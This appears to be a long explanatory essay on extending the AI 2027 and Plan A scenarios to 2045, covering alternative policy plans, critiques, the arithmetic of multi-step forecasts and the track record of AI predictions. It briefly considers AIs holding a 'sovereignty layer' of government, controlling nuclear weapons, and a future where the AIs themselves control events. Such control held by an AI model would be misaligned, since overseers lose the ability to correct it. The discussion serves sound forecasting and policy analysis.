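*AI 2040* leaves some questions for later. In a discussion of it on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on AI safety, a commenter quotes the space supplement on the problem of defining torture and slavery. The supplement suggests that an advanced superintelligence might have to reflect for some time to find the precise boundaries. That may be sensible in real life, but it does not help someone describing a court case in 2045.

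The treatment of other countries is also thin. They follow the rules and receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but according to Astral Codex Ten they have hardly any vote. People outside the United States get a smaller dividend. A commenter under *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI*, citing the scenario's appendix, says this is only because the writers, who would have preferred equal payments, didn't believe Americans would agree to them.

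### Four other plans and a test for policies

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours about four alternatives to Plan A. In Plan D, for "default" or "do nothing", companies go through the intelligence explosion as fast as they can, and the government puts AIs in charge of weapons and factories to stay ahead of China. In Plan C, the United States uses its lead to work on safety, but never slows down by more than a few months, because otherwise China would overtake it. Plan B adds sabotage against Chinese AI to gain more time. Plan S stops the creation of new AIs altogether.

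In the version of Plan S that Kokotajlo's group wrote, companies can keep using existing models and building data centres for them. He guesses that even this would transform the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did. Someone who wants a 2045 with strange technology but no superintelligence could start from Plan S.

AI Futures Project wrote a short scenario for each alternative because it believes in "scenario scrutiny", a test in which someone writes a detailed, plausible story of a policy succeeding. The group thinks most AI policy proposals would fail this test because the writer would either struggle to find such a story or discover side effects that the policy's supporters hadn't mentioned.

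Retraining, the favourite policy of the economists whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed, shows how the test works. To write a 2036 in which it succeeds, a writer has to name the jobs people retrain for. If AIs already do 85% of the work, these must be jobs where customers insist on a human, and there must be tens of millions of them. Perhaps a writer can find that many. If not, retraining only works in a world where AI improves much more slowly, and its supporters should say so.

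Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a good writer can make almost any policy succeed on paper, especially if the government in the story never makes a mistake. The comparison between the five plans is uneven in this respect. In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, negotiations with China fail because the United States won't let China verify US compliance, but in Plan A it does. A fairer test would assume the same quality of government, wise or foolish, for every plan.

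### Objections to Plan A

F-NEWS's *AI 2040*, a German commentary, objects that the scenario requires too many conditions to hold at once. Washington and Beijing would have to cooperate closely, companies would have to reveal their most valuable secrets, and somebody would have to solve alignment. Governments would also have to collect the companies' profits, though job cuts and even more concentrated wealth are the more likely first result. The commentary considers the scenario a useful warning but an unconvincing forecast.

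Kokotajlo and his colleagues would accept much of this. They put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these figures give a 4–17% chance that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks every alternative is worse. The low odds are a good reason not to treat the plan's 2040 as the expected one, though they are a weak argument against the plan if the alternatives have lower odds.

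Other critics doubt that the plan is politically realistic. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* calls it a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside greed and self-interest. Kokotajlo replied that his group was aiming for careful analysis, not persuasion, and hoped that more politically skilled people would turn it into something compelling. According to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian report that draws on the *Washington Post*, he also expects AI companies to dislike the plan. He predicts that an American president will one day panic about AI, and hopes that ideas like Plan A will be part of the public debate by then.

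A crisis could produce a different response, though. Csaba Tóth, a reader who admired the scenario, commented under the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues that the scenario never considers the US government taking over the AI companies. The government has the legal powers, many voters dislike the companies, and the candidate with the simplest answer has an advantage in an election about AI. He doubts that a president who believed superintelligence was coming would leave it in private hands. The omission is a serious gap in a scenario that depends on dozens of competing companies, and a world in which Washington nationalised them in 2029 would look different by 2035.

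By the time of the interview, Kokotajlo had changed his mind about the first step. He thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, he argued, so slowing one would slow the other. The plan could then start without a treaty, which removes one of the hardest conditions. China could also wait and see before giving anything up.

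In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a commenter also raises a technical doubt, asking what would happen if a secret project found a brainlike design that needs far less computing power. The reply is that such leaps have been rare, and that Plan A gives no special reason to expect more. Most of the estimate behind the 2040 date depends on this answer being right. The commenter on the Alignment Forum raises a related concern that, if all research is published, people might use the new techniques to make existing open models dangerous.

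*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rates a breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more neglected risk than a secret project. The dividend would make a breakdown more harmful. By 2036, more than nine in ten Americans have no job, and their income depends on computing power that the deal allows China to destroy. That is a powerful reason to keep the deal, but if it failed anyway, most of the country could lose its income within days. Neither *AI 2027* nor its endings contain anything like this, and such a breakdown would make a good branch point for a writer who finds Plan A too comfortable.

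A reader of Astral Codex Ten wanted more about a world in which AI's ability to improve itself stalls. This matters for an extension because several parts of the plan depend on rapid progress. Without expert-level AIs, there would be no 85% annual growth, no large dividend and no large workforce of alignment researchers, though the two countries would still have inspectors in each other's data centres.

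### The people who live in it

Kokotajlo is much less sure about society than about wealth. In the interview, he described people in 2037 living in new apartment buildings that robots built, with everything they need. He expected today's political factions to have been destroyed and rebuilt, and new ideologies to have replaced many old ones, but he didn't say what the new factions would believe. People would still think at human speed while talking to assistants that think 100 times faster. He guessed that society would therefore change at a speed in between, which humans would find bewildering and AIs would find very slow.

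*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, places the narrative halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty. The reviewer expects that, like most science fiction, it makes the future easier to understand and relate to than the real one will be. This was partly deliberate; according to Alexander, the group moved the division of the galaxies out of the main text because it might put off policymakers in Washington. Even so, one commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum found the scenario too "out there" to persuade politicians.

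The 2040 handover provokes the strongest reaction. Alexander says AIs would take over only the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents would still make everyday policy, but an AI would control the nuclear weapons and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. In the discussion of *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, one commenter calls a handover to AI in barely over a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and would prefer Plan S. Another replies that a ban on all AI progress can't last for millennia, and that the world would face the same choice again once the ban failed.

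Both have a point, but the layers are harder to separate than Alexander suggests. An AI that stops coups has to decide what counts as one. In 2045 it might have to judge whether a crowd surrounding a parliament is rebelling or protesting the government's cancellation of an election. Its answer would settle who makes everyday policy.

In a 2022 worldbuilding contest, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had asked for more detail about ordinary life. The contest fixed the main features of the end state and left entrants to work out how the world got there. Entries had to be set in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The United States, the European Union and China had to be in an uneasy balance. Entrants could not describe a dystopia or include a major war or other global catastrophe along the way.

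Each entry needed a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one data point for every year. Entrants also wrote two short stories about a day in someone's life, answered 13 questions and added a piece in another medium, such as art or music. Mako Yass won first prize with *To Light*. *Peace Through Prophecy*, by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, won one of the second prizes and is set in a world where people try many new forms of government.

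Entrants had to give two events and a number for every year of the timeline, so they could not skip the difficult years. They also had to answer questions on subjects they might otherwise have left out, such as how their world had kept general AI safe and avoided an arms race, and who made national decisions in each of the three powers. Other questions asked for the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%, a comparison of inequality with 2022, and human rights that people in the United States enjoyed more or less than before.

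The rules also made the task easier than it would be in reality. Entrants could assume that peace had lasted and only had to explain why, whereas Plan A's writers had to ask whether China would sign. But Plan A's dividend gives every American the same amount, so it doesn't show how a surgeon who lost her career in 2034 differs from a neighbour who bought shares in robot factories in 2030. Someone extending Plan A from 2040 to 2045 could start by answering the contest's life-expectancy question for each of them.

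## How much confidence a detailed later world deserves

For its contest, the Future of Life Institute asked for at least two events in every year from 2022 to 2045, or at least 48 in all. If each of 48 events had a 90% chance of happening once everything before it in the timeline had happened, the whole timeline would have a chance of 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.6%. Shorter chains are more likely to come true, but twelve steps that are each 80% likely, given the steps before them, still have only about a 7% chance of all happening. For a twelve-step story to have an even chance of coming true, every step would have to be about 94% likely.

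These percentages are conditional, meaning that each one assumes the earlier steps have already happened. The chance that three events A, B and C all occur is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

People who multiply the probabilities of successive steps can get a result that is far too low if they forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. In *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom* (2015), the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the later ones should be higher. If the chances were, for illustration, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, the overall probability would be about 13%.

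Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A long list of steps can also mislead by leaving out other routes to the same result. In the slowdown ending, a world government forms after a coup in China, but one could also form after a war or through a series of treaties. A tiny probability for one story is therefore weak evidence against the general picture.

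Branch points spread the probability even more thinly. Ten branch points with two outcomes each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible endings. If every outcome is equally likely, each ending has a chance of about 0.1%. If one outcome at each branch point is 80% likely, the most probable ending, in which the likelier outcome happens every time, still has a chance of only about 11%.

### Why a detailed story feels more likely

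Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because the detail must be true along with everything else, but people often feel that it does. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students were asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

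Another of their experiments is closer to scenario writing. In 1982 they asked 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Students made the same mistake about natural disasters, giving a 3.1% chance to a Californian earthquake causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, but only 2.2% to any North American flood that deadly.

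Part of the Linda result may be due to students taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, as some critics think. That doesn't explain the Istanbul result, because each forecaster saw only one version. The invasion made the diplomatic break easier to believe because it gave a reason for it. In the same way, giving each entry in a state table a cause makes the table easier to check, but it also makes the story written from it seem more likely than it is.

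Imagining an outcome can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 American election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the result it had imagined was more likely. Someone who has spent a year imagining and writing about a particular version of 2045 may come to think it more likely for the same reason.

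Tversky and Kahneman found that people made fewer errors when asked for counts instead of percentages. They asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of people gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible because the first group includes it. When asked how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25% made this error. A writer can likewise imagine 100 worlds that all match the state table for 2035, and ask how many of them reach 2045 with a working land registry in space.

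### One story for a family of worlds

In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that it is still valuable to work things out and offer specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones. Many details in *AI 2027* serve only as examples. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in a note that they are "not at all confident" about the type of contract through which the American government works with OpenBrain, and picked one to be concrete. A different contract would change hardly anything else in the story.

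A scenario can stand for a family of worlds that share a few main facts, and the family is much more probable than any one member. In the example with ten branch points, ten paths differ from the likeliest one at a single point, and 45 differ at two. Together with the likeliest path, these 56 paths have a combined probability of 68%. Real scenarios branch less regularly, because an early departure from the likeliest path can remove later branch points. A family can also be too broad to be useful, since one that includes every possible 2045 gives no information about what that year will be like.

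The builder estimates the probability of a family by conditional forecasting, which means listing the few facts that define the family and estimating the probability of each in order, assuming the earlier ones hold. The example below extends the slowdown ending, and all its figures are invented.

| Who controls the AIs at the end of 2035 | Chance | Chance that the chip treaty still holds in 2045, given this | Chance of both |
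|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| A committee | 35% | 60% | 21% |
| The AIs themselves, or nobody | 15% | 20% | 3% |

The treaty survives in 59% of these futures, usually with Congress in charge. But the table covers only futures that follow the slowdown ending. Someone who gives anything resembling that ending a 5% chance should give less than 2% to a 2045 in which Congress is in charge and the treaty holds.

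The same arithmetic helps to choose branch points. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts which near-term events would most change their forecasts of a distant outcome. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the committee splits by the end of 2032, and that Congress has a 60% chance of governing in 2045 if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%. Learning in 2032 whether the committee had split would move that figure to 60% or 10%, so the split deserves a branch point. If a treatment for ageing moved the figure only from 30% to 32%, the builder could leave it as a detail in this tree.

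Conditional forecasts are easy to mistake for causal claims. In the table, the treaty may do better under Congress only because congressional control and a successful treaty are both more likely when alignment has gone well. If so, a policy planner couldn't conclude that giving Congress control of the AIs would save the treaty. Also, nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never occurs.

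### How AI scenarios have done so far

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, has the longest record. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) independently graded 35 predictions from the scenario's entries for 2022 to 2024 as right, wrong, or ambiguous or partly right.

| Year predicted | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
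| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

This is impressive for a story written before ChatGPT. The grader rated how difficult each prediction was, and every wrong one was rated at least speculative. But the grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and nine to sixteen predictions a year are too few to measure how quickly accuracy falls. The grader compared the result with an earlier scoring of Isaac Asimov's forecasts, which did clearly worse, but called the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov had been looking 36 years ahead on average.

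For someone describing 2045, the errors matter more than the total score. The grader's impression was that technical predictions did better than those about society, and a long-range world includes far more about society than about chips. In the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo agreed that he had expected new chip factories too soon and had mostly been wrong that AI propaganda would split the internet into separate political camps. He had also predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, and by his count there were already billions.

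Assessments of *AI 2027*'s accuracy vary with who makes them, what they measure, and when. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, found progress about one month behind the scenario's predictions for the middle of that year. Those predictions were made only about four months ahead, so a one-month delay was fairly large.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by dividing the actual speed of progress by the predicted speed for each quantity. Overall, progress moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead repeated the comparison in August and put the pace at about 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

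Some of the results were far from 65%. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The leading American companies were at most two months apart, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months. That error could matter a lot later, because a company with rivals one month behind has much less room to slow down.

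Uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, scored lowest, moving at only 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo explained in a comment on Second Thoughts, a blog that had cited the figure, that his group had decided its starting estimate was too high. He said uplift had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower level.

By November 2026, a closely related measure was ahead of the scenario. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland,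 Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that AIs manage much shorter tasks in real research than the scenario predicted, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. Although the two findings support very different guesses about 2027, they could both be right, since Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic and a company can speed up its research without handing long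 projects to AI.

Other near-term forecasts of AI have a mixed record too. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) lists the annual report's grades for its own year-ahead forecasts. Of 69 predictions, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Yet in a survey about 2025 alone, forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

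None of these gradings covers the part of *AI 2027* that an extension depends on. A reader of Second Thoughts divides the scenario into a fairly normal story until early 2027 and a massive discontinuity after it, and objects that getting the first part right doesn't imply getting the second right. The acceleration at Anthropic weakens this objection a little, since AI research seems to be speeding up, but it isn't evidence about committees, treaties or a basic income. A commenter under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* makes a similar point about alignment, which nobody can yet grade like a benchmark.

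### What a two-year delay would change

The forecast dates have moved in both directions. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo's group had put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo's own median for when AI could replace a company's human programmers was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April it was mid-2028. By August it was November 2027, according to Lifland and colleagues. Lifland's median was then January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. In November, all of the update's writers thought AI would probably automate AI research during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed it down.

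A builder could respond by shifting all the dates in the story, which works for some parts of a later world but not others. For example, the Oversight Committee's vote could move from October 2027 to October 2029, with everything after it also happening two years later.

| Element | Two years later | Does it only move? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot growth | With yearly doubling, 18 billion robots at the end of 2040 instead of 71 billion | Yes |
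| Pay for work that AIs can do | Falls towards the cost of running them, but later | Yes |
| American leadership | A president elected in 2028 takes the decision, in the first year of a term | No |
| Chinese leadership | The Communist Party has held its 2027 congress, which may have changed who decides | No |
| Chips | If the world's stock doubles yearly (an invented rate), there are four times as many | No |
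| People's ages | Someone who was 88 when a treatment for ageing arrived is now 90, or dead | No |

The size of the chip stock affects the treaty. If the stock has quadrupled and inspectors miss 1.5% of it, the hidden chips equal 6% of the earlier stock. China might also make a larger share of the total by then. In Dean's scenario, where the decisive years come in the 2030s, China wins the race in one ending because of its growing chip output.

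The plot of the worked example, in which a land registry exposes the secret 2028 deal, fails if events happen two years later. As written, the scandal breaks in the summer of 2032, and the President loses in November. With the delay, the deal dates from 2030 and the scandal breaks in the summer of 2034. That November's election is a midterm, so voters can punish the President's party in Congress but can't remove the President. A delay of exactly four years would restore the presidential election, though probably with different candidates.

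Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had the United States restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024. *Introducing AI 2027* notes that this happened in late 2022. A grader can reasonably count that as a good prediction with the wrong date. But Chinese companies had well over a year longer to adapt than the scenario implied, and someone extending the scenario would have left out that extra time.

### Forecasts made decades ahead

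An extension to 2045 covers almost twenty years, and no AI scenario has a track record that long, but older forecasts do. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute think tank listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. The list included two-way pocket phones, but also programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

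In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Richard Albright (2002) had a panel judge whether each forecast innovation had arrived in time, and fewer than half had. The figure was about 80% in computing and communications, which Albright attributed to steady trends in the underlying technology, such as falling costs. If a later world depended on ten independent innovations, each with an 80% chance of arriving in time, the chance of all ten doing so would be about 11%. If each had a 45% chance, it would be about one in 3,000.

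The result for computing is encouraging, since AI also depends on measurable trends. But Albright's panel graded individual inventions, not the society that used them, and those inventions came from human researchers. If AIs do a century of research in a decade, more of the listed inventions might arrive early, and the smooth trends behind the 80% might not last. A commenter under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander on a modern forecast that went wrong, Ajeya Cotra's detailed 2020 forecast of transformative AI. It came close on spending and the price of computing power, but most of its error came from assuming that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%.

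Luke Muehlhauser (2019) looked for a more general answer in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the funder now called Coefficient Giving. He studied past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and concluded that he could learn little from them. Many were too vague to judge, few came with probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare them with, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy. Builders therefore can't get a hit rate for 2045 from his review. It does suggest that they should make claims specific enough to grade, such as "Congress has not rejected an AI-drafted budget since 2036" rather than "AI has transformed politics by 2040".

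The best long-range study is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Philip Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). It uses estimates that experts made in 1988 and 1997 of the chance that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers compared the accuracy of specialists in each subject with that of experts in other fields.

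Specialists did better on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time. So knowledge can still help after 25 years, at least on some questions. However, the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Someone who expects no change will usually be right about such things, but would be badly wrong about an economy that doubles every year. The specialists' advantage also depended on a few events. It disappeared when the researchers recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had happened before 2022.

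### Whether scenarios improve decisions

Writing a detailed scenario can be useful even if the scenario doesn't come true. Kokotajlo told Collier that when he reached 2026 in his first scenario, he had to ask what chatbots would come to say about themselves and their place in the world, a question he would have missed without writing a full story. Writing can also change his mind about how plausible something is, when each step turns out to make sense or when he can't repair a hole in the plot. And people who argue about a "fast takeoff" can compare stories to find out whether they mean the same thing.

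It is harder to establish whether readers then make better decisions. The usual example of success is Shell, whose planners described an oil supply crisis before the one in 1973 and are said to have helped the company react faster than its rivals. One case isn't enough to show that the scenarios made the difference, and companies that prepared for the wrong crisis have less reason to publicize it.

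Experiments have mostly measured judgements, because researchers can't wait decades to see which decisions turned out well. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker found that business students who worked with several scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which helps if they had been overconfident. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues tested professionals in *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (2015) and found no overall change in confidence. The professionals judged an investment more favourably after seeing it do well in a scenario, and less favourably after seeing it do badly. Those who used several scenarios tended to prefer more flexible investments. These results give some reason to write more than one later world, and to be wary of showing a decision-maker only one.

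Scenarios can also make forecasts worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes asking experts to think through possible futures for Canada and Japan in growing detail. The experts began to find so many of these futures plausible that the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The most open-minded experts were the most affected. Making the probabilities add up to 100% would at least expose the problem, which is another reason to put every later world in a table with its alternatives.

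For a real decision, the builder can ask which choice holds up across the worlds in the table. The blogger Zvi applies this to timing in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence can't arrive in 2027 or if it fails whenever the crucial events take longer. A pension fund deciding on a thirty-year power line could compare three versions of 2045: one with a robot economy, one in which AI progress stalled around 2030, and one in which the datacentres that were going to buy the power were destroyed after a treaty broke down. If the line loses money only in the last case, the fund can look for a customer other than a datacentre before it builds.
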